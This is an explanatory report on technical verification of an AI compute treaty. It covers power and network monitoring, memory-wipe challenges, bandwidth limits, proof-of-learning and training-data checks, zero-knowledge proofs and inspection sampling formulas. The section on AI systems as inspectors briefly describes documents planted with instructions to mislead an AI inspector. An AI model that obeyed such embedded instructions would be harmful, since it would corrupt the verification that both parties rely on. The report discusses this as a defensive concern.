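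The scheme of Baker and colleagues includes power meters among its analogue sensors. The meters allow a second comparison that does not depend on B's records, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. If B declares that all 10,000 chips trained for 28 days and then stood idle, but the meter shows them busy for 90 days, the declaration omits 62 days of work. The agency can check the meter against heat sensors in the cooling system.

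A power reading gives much less information about the kind of work the chips are doing. If B declares inference but secretly trains a model, the chips may use about the same amount of electricity. Researchers have therefore tried to recognise jobs by how the readings change over time. The working draft cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used data on power, temperature, memory, clock speed and utilisation to distinguish training from inference and to estimate the size of the model being run.

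The best accuracy reported for such classifiers, 95 per cent, came from tests with cooperative operators. Even with the same accuracy under a treaty, the Agency would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. That error rate is acceptable for deciding which records to open first, but far too high to support an accusation. A prover that disguised its work would presumably cause more errors.

CSET's *AI Verification* proposes a related device that would measure the electromagnetic radiation a system emits while running approved code. A change in the radiation could indicate that somebody had altered the system. CSET says more research is needed to judge whether the method is feasible.

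### Timed memory challenges

A memory challenge tests what a server is storing. Suppose B says that a server holds only an approved model. A device controlled by the Agency requests the data at an unpredictable place in that model and times the reply. According to the working draft, reading from the server's own memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. Random delays on a well-tuned connection are around 0.1 microseconds, so the device should detect the difference if it is right next to the server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect it.

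The Agency can use the same idea to show that a server has no room for hidden data. It has B fill the server's whole memory with random-looking numbers, then asks for the numbers stored at unpredictable locations. If B answers every request in time, the numbers must have overwritten whatever was there before. B would lose the progress of a secret training run unless it had saved the weights elsewhere, and taps would make it harder to move the weights out and back.

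Amodo Design, a hardware company that also works on network taps, describes its tests of this method in *Memory Wipes*. To avoid sending large amounts of data to each server, Amodo sends a short starting value from which the server computes the rest. Every number is the hash of several earlier ones, so B cannot delete most of them and quickly recompute the one the Agency requests. Amodo allows one millisecond for a reply. Its test processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recovering a missing number would take at least 65,536.

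An early version ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. Amodo then measured the method's speed on hardware with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaling the results up to a compute tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system gives an estimate of 43 minutes for everything except the disks.

Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, but it averaged about 160 mebibytes per second over the whole disk and took around an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that speed, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take about 24 hours to fill. Writing to several drives at once might help, but Amodo has not tested this yet.

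These times limit how often the Agency could demand a wipe. A daily wipe that leaves out the disks, or a monthly wipe that includes them, would take up about 3 per cent of B's computing time. The servers must also wipe everything at the same time, because B could otherwise move hidden data from one device to another. Amodo expects that less than a gibibyte per system will have to stay untouched, for the operating system and drivers. This is far too little for the weights of a large model, though enough for a small program.

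### Limits on bandwidth between chips

The Agency could require B to keep the traffic between groups of chips below a fixed rate, instead of recording it. Each group would have enough bandwidth to receive questions and send answers, but too little to combine its training results with those of other groups.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. In ordinary training, each copy of the model has to exchange about 1.3 terabytes per update, perhaps every ten seconds. A group of 72 chips running the model for inference needs only about 1.4 megabytes per second. At a limit of around one megabyte per second, a single training exchange would take more than two weeks.

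They also tested the idea on two servers, each with two older Nvidia A100 chips. In one comparison, training produced about one gigabyte per second of traffic between the servers, 100,000 times the roughly ten kilobytes per second that inference produced. Image generation came closest to their limit of one megabyte per second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second.

A later test used DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections. The servers exchanged results only once every 500 steps, and total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still produced peaks of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, so the monitor detected them.

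Better methods might make training possible within the limit. Suppose that B trains the DeepSeek-sized model with 500 ten-second steps between exchanges and compresses each exchange a hundredfold. At one megabyte per second, every 83 minutes of training would require an exchange lasting just under four hours. The run would then take almost four times as long as normal, which a patient state might accept. The Agency would have to follow research on distributed training and lower the limit when necessary, but it could not set the limit below what genuine inference needs.

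The limit also does not restrict training within a group. At 40 per cent utilisation, 256 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 113 days, so a ban at MIRI's threshold would require smaller groups. Reaching 10²⁵ would take them about three years. Reinforcement learning is another weakness, since it consists largely of inference and may need little communication between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether the limit would constrain it.

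Their version is only software, so installing it takes just a few person-weeks. But it runs on the prover's own servers, and they call it trivially spoofable. It also takes a reading only every 15 seconds. A hard limit in a separate device would be more convincing, and they report that Amodo Design has built a prototype using network cards with their own processors. Such a device would need an exception for loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeds the limit.

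### Readiness and cost

Taps are the closest to being ready for use, because other industries already rely on similar equipment. The German stock exchange has 60 FPGA-based devices that copy and timestamp trading traffic, and traders, like AI developers, have reasons to hide things from regulators. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also report physical prototypes of taps for AI verification by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026.

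The more secure gateway that Cankaya and colleagues describe exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but the 100,000-chip data centre in their example would send out around 320 gigabits per second. They argue that specialised hardware can make up the difference, since a circuit that hashes 410 gigabits per second would take up only 13 per cent of an FPGA that costs about $4,000. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

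The hardware would be cheap for a data centre of any size. Cankaya estimates that the parts for taps on the outer cables of a site with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, even if the traffic is a hundred times what he expects. Storing the original traffic would cost more. For the site with 100,000 chips, B would need about €22.5 million of disks for each year of records, though this assumes very wasteful storage and is still less than 1 per cent of the cost of the site. A faulty tap could also be expensive, because it would cut the only outside connection of a unit of 256 chips, which may earn $100,000 a day.

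Nobody has shown that the parts work together against a state that is trying to defeat them. Cankaya lists several unanswered practical questions, including how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how a device should raise an alarm if the two sides' processors disagree. *Fides*, an open-source software model of such a system, summarises Amodo's status report on the necessary engineering work. The summary lists work on exactly repeatable inference as not started, defences against hidden signals as not on track, and memory wipes as uncertain.

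Only simple taps on outer cables could therefore plausibly be installed within weeks or months, and only after a successful trial. Cankaya names the supply of optical switches as a possible bottleneck for links between chips. Nobody has published a tested timetable for equipping all the large data centres in even one country.

### Would owners move to unmonitored hardware?

One reader of the working draft objected that the main burden would be on software. Inspectors can repeat a job exactly only if every part of the system, including the manufacturer's code, behaves the same way each time. Any update could change that behaviour, so owners would have to stop updating or keep testing for changes. This burden would affect both honest and dishonest work, and owners would have a strong incentive to move both to chips outside the scheme.

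Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that DeepSeek had made its V4 model's inference code fully repeatable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where software varies more and each step depends on the ones before. Cankaya's advice to start with inference suggests he sees the difficulty too.

The objection is strongest for a voluntary scheme. Under a treaty, owners of large clusters would have no legal way to leave, but they could move work to states that had not joined, split it among clusters below the registration limit or press their governments for exemptions. If many honest owners did this, unmonitored computing would no longer look suspicious, and the Agency would lose a useful signal. Cankaya treats the search for undeclared data centres as a separate problem that must be solved first, and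 he expects the solution to be more political than technical.

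## Checking a declared training run

Chips and network taps would give the Agency a file of hashes from B's data centre. At the end of its 90-day run, B has a finished model and a training transcript that supposedly accounts for those hashes. The Agency has to decide whether the run described in the transcript produced this model.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets two requirements for the transcript. It must be faithful, meaning that training on the declared data with the declared settings really leads from each checkpoint to the next. It must also be unique, so that B cannot find a different, harmless dataset that would really lead to the same final weights. Without uniqueness, B could take a model it had trained on forbidden data, declare it the starting point of a new run, train it a little further on harmless data, and submit a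 transcript in which every step was true.

Inspectors could test faithfulness by repeating the whole run, but this would take as much computing as the original. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did so routinely would need as much computing as all AI developers combined. Practical methods therefore involve repeating small parts of the run or looking for traces that real training leaves in the weights.

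### Retraining random segments

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that a model is theirs. Adapted to a treaty, it has four steps:

1. B saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and immediately gives the Agency its hash. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
2. After the run, the Agency picks some segments at random.
3. For each of these, B produces the checkpoints at both ends, which must match their hashes, along with the data, code and settings. Inspectors load the earlier checkpoint and repeat the training.
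4. The inspectors measure how far their weights are from B's later checkpoint.

Repeated training rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the parties need a tolerance. The usual measure is

error = ‖*Ŵ* − *W*₂‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*₁‖ + ‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are B's two checkpoints, *Ŵ* is the inspectors' result, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists of weights. If the weights move about 100 units during the segment and the inspectors end up 2 units from B's checkpoint, the error is 2 per cent. Honest repetitions on the same hardware show how much error is normal. A tolerance close to that level risks false accusations, while a generous one leaves room for undeclared training.

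Inspectors can also check the transcript against the hashes that the chips recorded independently. B produces the stored shard, which must match the hash exactly, and the inspectors compare the shard with their retrained weights within the tolerance. They need the stored shard because any rounding difference in their retrained weights would change the hash. Together, the two comparisons tie the transcript to work that the chips did.

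Suppose B's run has 1,000 segments of a little over two hours each, and the Agency rechecks ten. That takes 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent of the original compute. With 10,000 chips like B's, inspectors would need about 22 hours, and with 1,000 chips about nine days. If B has falsified a share *f* of the segments, and retraining always exposes a false one, the chance that the Agency misses them all is roughly (1 − *f*)¹⁰:

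| Share of segments falsified | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

Ten checks will almost certainly expose a transcript that is mostly invented, but they will probably miss ten false segments out of 1,000. Those ten segments contain 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, three times what MIRI's draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model.

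The Agency can improve its odds by looking at all the checkpoints before it chooses. A segment is worth retraining if the weights change by an unusually large amount or the model suddenly gets much better at predicting text it has not trained on. B therefore has to keep all the checkpoints, which take up about 600 terabytes for a model with 300 billion weights at 16 bits each. It must also save the running averages that the training software uses to set the size of each update, because inspectors can't continue the run correctly without them.

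Other researchers soon produced false transcripts that passed the original scheme's checks. They exploited the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data. The scheme also aimed to stop only cheaters who use less computing than the original run took. That suits a dispute over a stolen model, since a thief who must pay for a full training run gains little from the theft. But a state that wants to hide a forbidden model might be willing to pay for a second run.

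### Tying the model to its data

Proof-of-training-data, the subject of the paper by Choi and colleagues, takes away much of this freedom. Before training, B computes a random seed from the dataset itself:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*dₙ*) ∘ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the pieces of training data, H is a hash function, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and *r* is a random number that B chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known programs then turn the seed *s* into the starting weights and the order of the data. Inspectors can later recompute the seed from the hashes of the data alone.

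If B replaces one document in its declaration, the seed and the entire data order change, and the new order won't match the checkpoints. B also can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches each document.

To find out whether B really followed the declared order, inspectors can use a side effect of training. A model temporarily predicts the text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen. The usual measure of prediction error is called the loss. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

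*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on *d*.

Suppose a checkpoint has an average loss of 3.20 on unseen documents and 3.12 on documents from the segment just before it. Average memorisation for that segment is then 0.08. It should have been close to zero at the previous checkpoint and should gradually fade at later ones. If the rise comes at the wrong checkpoint or not at all, the segment needs retraining.

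Inspectors only have to run the model for this test, which takes much less compute than training it. Choi and colleagues used 1 per cent of the data in each segment and put the requirement at 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. For B's run that is about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than retraining ten segments would take, but the test covers all 1,000 segments.

Inspectors can use the same measurements to detect whether B skipped part of the declared data. They rank unseen documents by how much the model's memorisation of them rose during the segment, and find the level below which the lowest tenth fall. If B left out half of the declared documents, about a tenth of that half should also fall below this level, because the model never saw them. That would be at least 5 per cent of the segment's documents. Inspectors can therefore divide the percentage of the segment's documents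 that fall below the level by 10 per cent to estimate an upper limit on the share B left out. If 5 per cent fall below it, B should have left out at most half.

Choi and colleagues tried these methods on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also confirmed the memorisation effect on three published Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. On GPT-2 they simulated four kinds of false transcript:

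| False transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Two different runs presented as one | The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the model had no memory of data from before it |
| Invented checkpoints between real ones | Loss on unseen text looked normal, but the memorisation pattern was missing |
| Undeclared extra data in one segment | The memorisation test found nothing, but the change in the weights looked suspicious and retraining confirmed it |
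| Declared data left out | The memorisation test distinguished even a 5% omission from none |

The extra data was 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more text from a collection of program code. Inspectors can't measure memorisation of documents they don't have, so they rely on retraining to find such additions. Choi and colleagues concede that inspectors would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or very small changes to the weights that plant a hidden behaviour. They add that combinations of attacks might defeat tests that catch each one separately.

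Memorisation was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but B's model would be 300 times the size of the largest tested. The effect also seemed weaker near the end of training, when updates are smaller. More fundamentally, the seed can only cover data that exist before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own data during training, so the method doesn't apply. That stage can take a substantial share of the compute, as it did for DeepSeek's R1, so a treaty with no way to check it would have a large gap.

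### Why repeated runs differ

Choi and colleagues assumed that hardware noise makes it impossible to reproduce a long training run exactly. Later work casts doubt on that assumption, which weakens the case for tolerating differences between a rerun and the original.

Most of the differences come from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two fours first, it would get 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up very long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and software.

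For inference, the order is usually fixed once somebody knows the conditions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary software and got identical results down to the last bit when he repeated a job under the same conditions. Different physical chips of the same type agreed too. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, whose software let parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. To repeat a job exactly, an inspector needs to know:

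- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the owner divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the batch size, or how many requests the chips processed together, at each step

The first four rarely change, so the extra records amount to little more than one number per step. Leaving out an item can matter a great deal. Cankaya found that a model's intermediate results differed by 1 to 5 per cent between two versions of Nvidia's software several releases apart.

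These differences could help the Agency detect hidden work. If B secretly adds its own requests to a batch of customers' requests, the batch size changes and often the rounding does too, so the answers will not match the declared conditions. The check could miss some additions, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. Inspectors might not need B's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips. He tested it on one of the two main building blocks of a model with four billion weights, and it matched every value on four types of chip. By his figures, about 30 server processors could recheck 3,200 typical requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. That would give a 96 per cent chance of catching a prover that misreports one request in 1,000.

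If the Agency doesn't have all this information, it can use a statistical test instead. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the verifier runs the prover's inputs and outputs through the declared model with the declared settings, including the random seed for choosing words. The verifier then tests whether the remaining differences look like harmless rounding or like another model, number format or setting. Some uncertainty remains, and a prover could hide data in it. According to *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the better a permitted computation predicts B's output, the less room the output has for the results of secret work.

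Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference because it includes a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and because the chips must then combine their results. Some common software for both steps adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which can change the result slightly, and any difference carries over into every later update. Cankaya tested only inference, though he notes that repeatable alternatives exist for training and that leading developers already prefer them.

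Developers also have a commercial reason to verify inference. Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights, according to the page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*. Developers can use such a system to guard against tampering by their own staff.

Exactly repeatable training is nevertheless possible on a small scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced the training of GPT-2 exactly on three types of Nvidia chip by calculating with extra precision, rounding after each step and recording how they rounded borderline values. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report that exact repeatability slowed the training of a model with seven billion weights on eight H100 chips by 1.6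 to 8.2 per cent. At the upper figure, B's 90-day run would take about a week longer. The slowdown is much greater when engineers split single layers of a model across chips, as they often do for very large models, because today's repeatable settings then reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

Exact repetition would let inspectors compare hashes instead of distances. It would also let a referee settle disputes with little computation. Suppose A's and B's computers each retrain a segment of 1,000 updates and finish with different hashes. The referee compares their hashes at update 500. If the hashes match, the computers first differ in the second half of the segment, and if not, in the first half. Repeatedly halving the range this way finds the first update at which they differ in at most ten comparisons. *Verde (2025)* continues the search inside that update until it reaches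 a single operation, which the referee can calculate itself.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

All these methods require someone to examine B's weights and data, even if only inside an isolated room. B could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, B could prove that the model it committed to gives a particular answer to a particular question.

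To build the proof, B's computer rewrites the calculation as a huge set of equations between whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. The Agency then sends random challenges. A method called sumcheck can reduce a claim about the sum of a billion numbers to about 30 short rounds of challenge and reply. A false value anywhere would almost certainly lead to a contradiction. A public table lists the values of functions that are awkward to write as equations, and B proves that each value it used appears there.

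Checking such a proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is slow. AI chips are designed for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for one step of fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights.

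Their survey covers most of the leading systems. A similar comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers Kaizen, which proves complete training steps.

| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Reading 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds, one A100 |
| zkGPT (2025) | One pass through GPT-2 | 124 million | 21.8 seconds, server processor |
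| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 270 million | 0.7 seconds per token at best |
| zkAgent | A whole generated text | 124 million | 0.3 seconds per token |
| Attestable (2026) | Generated text | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token, one H100 |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds, one A100 |
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | 10 million | 882 seconds |

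The hardware and conditions differ too much for the ratios to measure progress. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a calculation of about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, which the same chip could do in well under a second. Attestable's figure of 53 tokens per second would make proofs fast enough for everyday use, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the company had not disclosed its proof system as of 12 August 2026. A rival state would be unlikely to accept a proof if its own cryptographers couldn't check that the system was sound.

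Proofs of training are much further from practical use. Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, and the method covers a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small addition to the model. If the same ratio held for B's full run, a complete proof would take about 250 years on B's chips. Proving ten of the 1,000 segments would take two and a half years, whereas inspectors could retrain them in a day. The ratio would probably be higher for full training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that a proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

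They also object that existing proofs cover a whole-number version of the calculation rather than the floating-point arithmetic the chips performed. This difference may be acceptable for inference, but the Agency wants to know what B's chips did during training.

Their own design requires proof for only a random sample of results. B commits in advance to its data, starting weights and model design. During training, its chips hash selected intermediate results and network taps hash the traffic between servers. The Agency then names a training step and some random positions in that step's results. B repeats the step on ordinary chips and proves that the numbers at those positions follow from the committed data and weights. With 4,605 positions, B's chance of hiding errors in 1 per cent of the results would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

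Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add $2–10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run and that a working version could be ready in about three years, by mid-2029. They have not built it, and they list 13 open problems. They regard a proof of the backward pass as the riskiest of these. Kaizen had already produced one for a model with ten million weights, contrary to their claim that nobody has managed it for a million or more, but a proof in the chips' own arithmetic would still be new. The design also excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are now of this last type, so a treaty could not rely on the design in its present form.

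MIRI's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends rerunning computations in an isolated room as the first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback once they mature. The resources each method needs support that order for training, but proofs could become the better choice much sooner for checking single answers from a finished model.

### From a verified transcript to a rule

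Once the Agency trusts the transcript, it can easily apply a compute rule. Inspectors take the number of weights (*P*) and tokens (*D*) from the transcript and calculate 6 × *P* × *D*. For B's 300 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens, this gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the starting weights came from the committed seed, the Agency also knows that no earlier training is missing from the total.

Retraining also helps inspectors check the declared utilisation. If B declared 12 per cent but its software reaches 40 per cent when inspectors rerun a segment on the same chips, B has to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time. Breakdowns could account for some of the difference, but hardly most of it.

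The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would apply the limit during the run. B would promise a maximum at the start, and each proof would add the latest step's FLOP to a running total. B could not produce a valid proof for a step that took the total over the maximum. The limit covers only the declared run, so B could still continue on other chips.

To check a rule about training data, inspectors can examine a random sample of the data behind the seed. If they read 10,000 documents and find nothing forbidden, they can be 95 per cent confident that forbidden documents make up less than about 0.03 per cent of the total. If documents are of similar length, B's 17 trillion tokens could still include up to about five billion tokens of text on cyberattacks. For fine-tuning, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs (2025)* describes a proof that fails if the developer uses a document outside the approved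 set, exceeds a quota or skips an update, but somebody still has to decide which documents to approve.

A rule on test results needs a different safeguard, because B could train its model to do well on a test it knows in advance. In the scheme by Liang and colleagues, B first commits to the weights, and the Agency then chooses the test questions. B proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The time this proof takes does not depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds per 512-token text on one A100, so a test of 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours. They added up measurements of the separate operations to get this estimate and have not timed a complete proof.

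The score is evidence about the model, not about how B trained it. Because tests can miss abilities, Choi and colleagues see knowledge of the training data as a way to choose what to test. If the data include many examples of software attacks, for instance, inspectors know to test for the ability to carry them out.

### AI systems as inspectors

Even a small sample can be too large for human inspectors to read. One ten-thousandth of B's training data is 1.7 billion tokens, which would take one person about 30 years to read at eight hours a day. B may also refuse to let any foreign inspector read it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could inspect secret data and release only a harmless result, such as whether the data contain forbidden material. They estimated that this was one to four years away, a period that has already begun. They warn that a model capable of this task may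 not be trustworthy enough to use.

When violations are rare, even a low error rate can make most flagged documents false alarms. Suppose an AI inspector reads a million documents, of which 100 are forbidden, and flags 95 per cent of the forbidden ones and 1 per cent of the others. The Agency then receives about 10,100 flagged documents, fewer than one in 100 of which are forbidden. If a second inspector with the same error rates reads only the flagged documents, about 190 remain, of which 90 are forbidden. That is few enough for people to review under whatever restrictions B has accepted.

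This calculation assumes that the two inspectors make unrelated mistakes. A and B could each supply one, which would also mean that neither has to trust the other's model. But models trained on similar text may well miss the same things.

The Agency could measure the error rates itself by planting known examples among the documents, as long as the inspector can't tell them from the rest. Text that B writes to mislead the inspector is a more serious problem. A language model reads its instructions and the documents in the same form, so a document could contain instructions to the inspector. Scher and Thiergart consider better resistance to this manipulation a precondition for using AI inspectors. The Agency would therefore have to include deliberate deception in its tests, and repeat them whenever either side changed its model.

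## Deciding how much to sample

Whether inspectors retrain segments, open hashes or examine chips, they can check only a small part of what B has. If they find nothing wrong, A will want to know how large a breach they could still have missed. The Agency therefore needs a way to calculate its sample sizes in advance.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that a share *p* of B's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, and inspectors pick chips at random. Each check misses the evidence with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As in the search for hidden sites, the chance of at least one find is therefore

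1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The same rule gives an upper limit on the share when inspectors find nothing. If the share were 0.1 per cent, a check of 3,000 chips would find nothing with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. After such a result, the Agency can say with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below about 0.1 per cent. This means that inspectors would have detected a breach of that size or larger at least 95 times in 100, not that B is innocent with a probability of 95 per cent. At this confidence level, the limit after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n*.

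| Share to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula does not depend on how many chips B owns, so 3,000 clean checks give the same bound for 200,000 chips as for 20 million. For a small fleet the bound is slightly better, because inspectors don't check the same chip twice. If ten of 10,000 chips are incriminating, a sample of 3,000 different chips has only a 2.8 per cent chance of missing all ten.

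### Why a small share may still matter

The treaty limits FLOP, so the same share of chips matters more in a larger fleet. If B has 200,000 chips, 0.1 per cent of them is 200 chips. Running constantly at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. In a fleet of 20 million, the same share is 20,000 chips, which could perform 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is two-thirds of the highest estimate of training compute for any model so far, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data.

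The Agency therefore has to start from the size of the training run it wants to catch and calculate what share of chips to check. A year-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 32 chips at full speed. To rule out such a run among 200,000 chips with 95 per cent confidence, inspectors would need about 19,000 clean checks, nearly a tenth of the fleet. Nobody has settled how small a breach the parties could ignore. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists as open questions what scale of covert training would defeat a slowdown and whether that would take more than one run.

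### Shavit's formula for chip inspections

Shavit's formula works back from the size of the run in this way. It applies to chips that take random snapshots of the weights in their memory, and gives the number of chips *s* that inspectors must check in each monitoring period:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − (*H* / *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ / *T*

Here *H* is the size of the run, not the speed of a chip as in the EU's formula. The symbol *q* replaces Shavit's *p* because *p* already stands for a share.

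| Symbol | Meaning | Shavit's estimate | 2026 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* | Desired probability of detection | 90% | 90% |
| *H* | Size of the run in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| *a* | FLOP one chip can perform per day | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| *T* | Length of the run in days | 365 | 365 |
| *C* | Number of chips in the stock | 10 million | 20 million |
| *f* | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
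| *T*ₘ | Days in a monitoring period | 30 | 30 |
| 365 × *s* / *T*ₘ | Checks per year | 232,000 | 15,300 |

The term *H* / *aT* is the number of chips the run needs if they all work at full speed, and dividing it by *C* gives the run's share of the stock. But a chip from the run provides evidence only if it has taken a snapshot. The chance that it took at least one during the period is 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ), where e is about 2.718. With 0.1 snapshots a day for 30 days, this chance is 95 per cent. Multiplying it by the run's share of the stock gives *p* in the basic rule. The two logarithms then give the number of checks needed over the whole run, and *T*ₘ / *T* divides them among the monitoring periods.

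Shavit applied the formula to a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP somewhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Such a run needs about 105 chips for a year, or one in every 96,000. Inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners send them to a central site, so the Agency would need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. His figure covers only the chip checks, and the Agency would need more staff to examine transcripts and search for undeclared data centres.

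Using fewer chips for longer would barely help B avoid detection, because a run on half as many chips takes twice as long and each chip goes through twice as many rounds of checks. Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times as long would reduce the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. The number of checks needed therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the computing the whole stock can do in a year to the size of the run. With the settings in the table, inspectors need about 2.4 checks a year for each unit of that ratio.

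Shavit promises detection only for runs that reach at least 2*H*, because a snapshot from before the run passes *H* is not incriminating. B could have stopped training at that point. If the Agency wants to catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP with the stated probability, the treaty has to set the limit at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which doubles the number of checks.

### The numbers for 2026

In the 2026 example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 3,170 H100s for a year, or one in every 6,300 chips in a stock of 20 million. The Agency could do the 15,300 checks with about 15 inspectors. This is far fewer than Shavit estimated, mainly because the run in this example is ten times as large.

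The world's stock of AI chips was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it has grown quickly since. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July estimate that just over 60 very large sites have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27 per cent of the world total. That implies a world stock of about 44 million, which may be too high because some of those sites are still under construction.

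Sales figures suggest that it is at least plausible. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, which was 65.5 per cent of the total for five large suppliers, so the total was about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales have since grown at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5-fold a year, the stock was about 33 million in mid-2026 and will be about 53 million at the end of the year.

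With 44 million H100s, the Agency needs 33,600 checks a year and about 34 inspectors. It would need the same numbers for 11 million chips that are four times as fast, because only the product of *a* and *C* matters.

The speed of the chips is less certain. Shavit's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is for 16-bit arithmetic, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes that major AI companies now widely use 8-bit formats for training. If B does too, it needs only half as many chips, and the Agency has to make twice as many checks. But the formula also assumes that chips run at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, B would need 2.5 times as many chips, and the number of checks would fall from 66,500 to 26,600.

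| Size of run to detect | Checks per year, 20 million H100-equivalents | 44 million | 44 million, 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 15,300 | 33,600 | 66,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 153,000 | 336,000 | 665,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 million | 3.4 million | 6.7 million |

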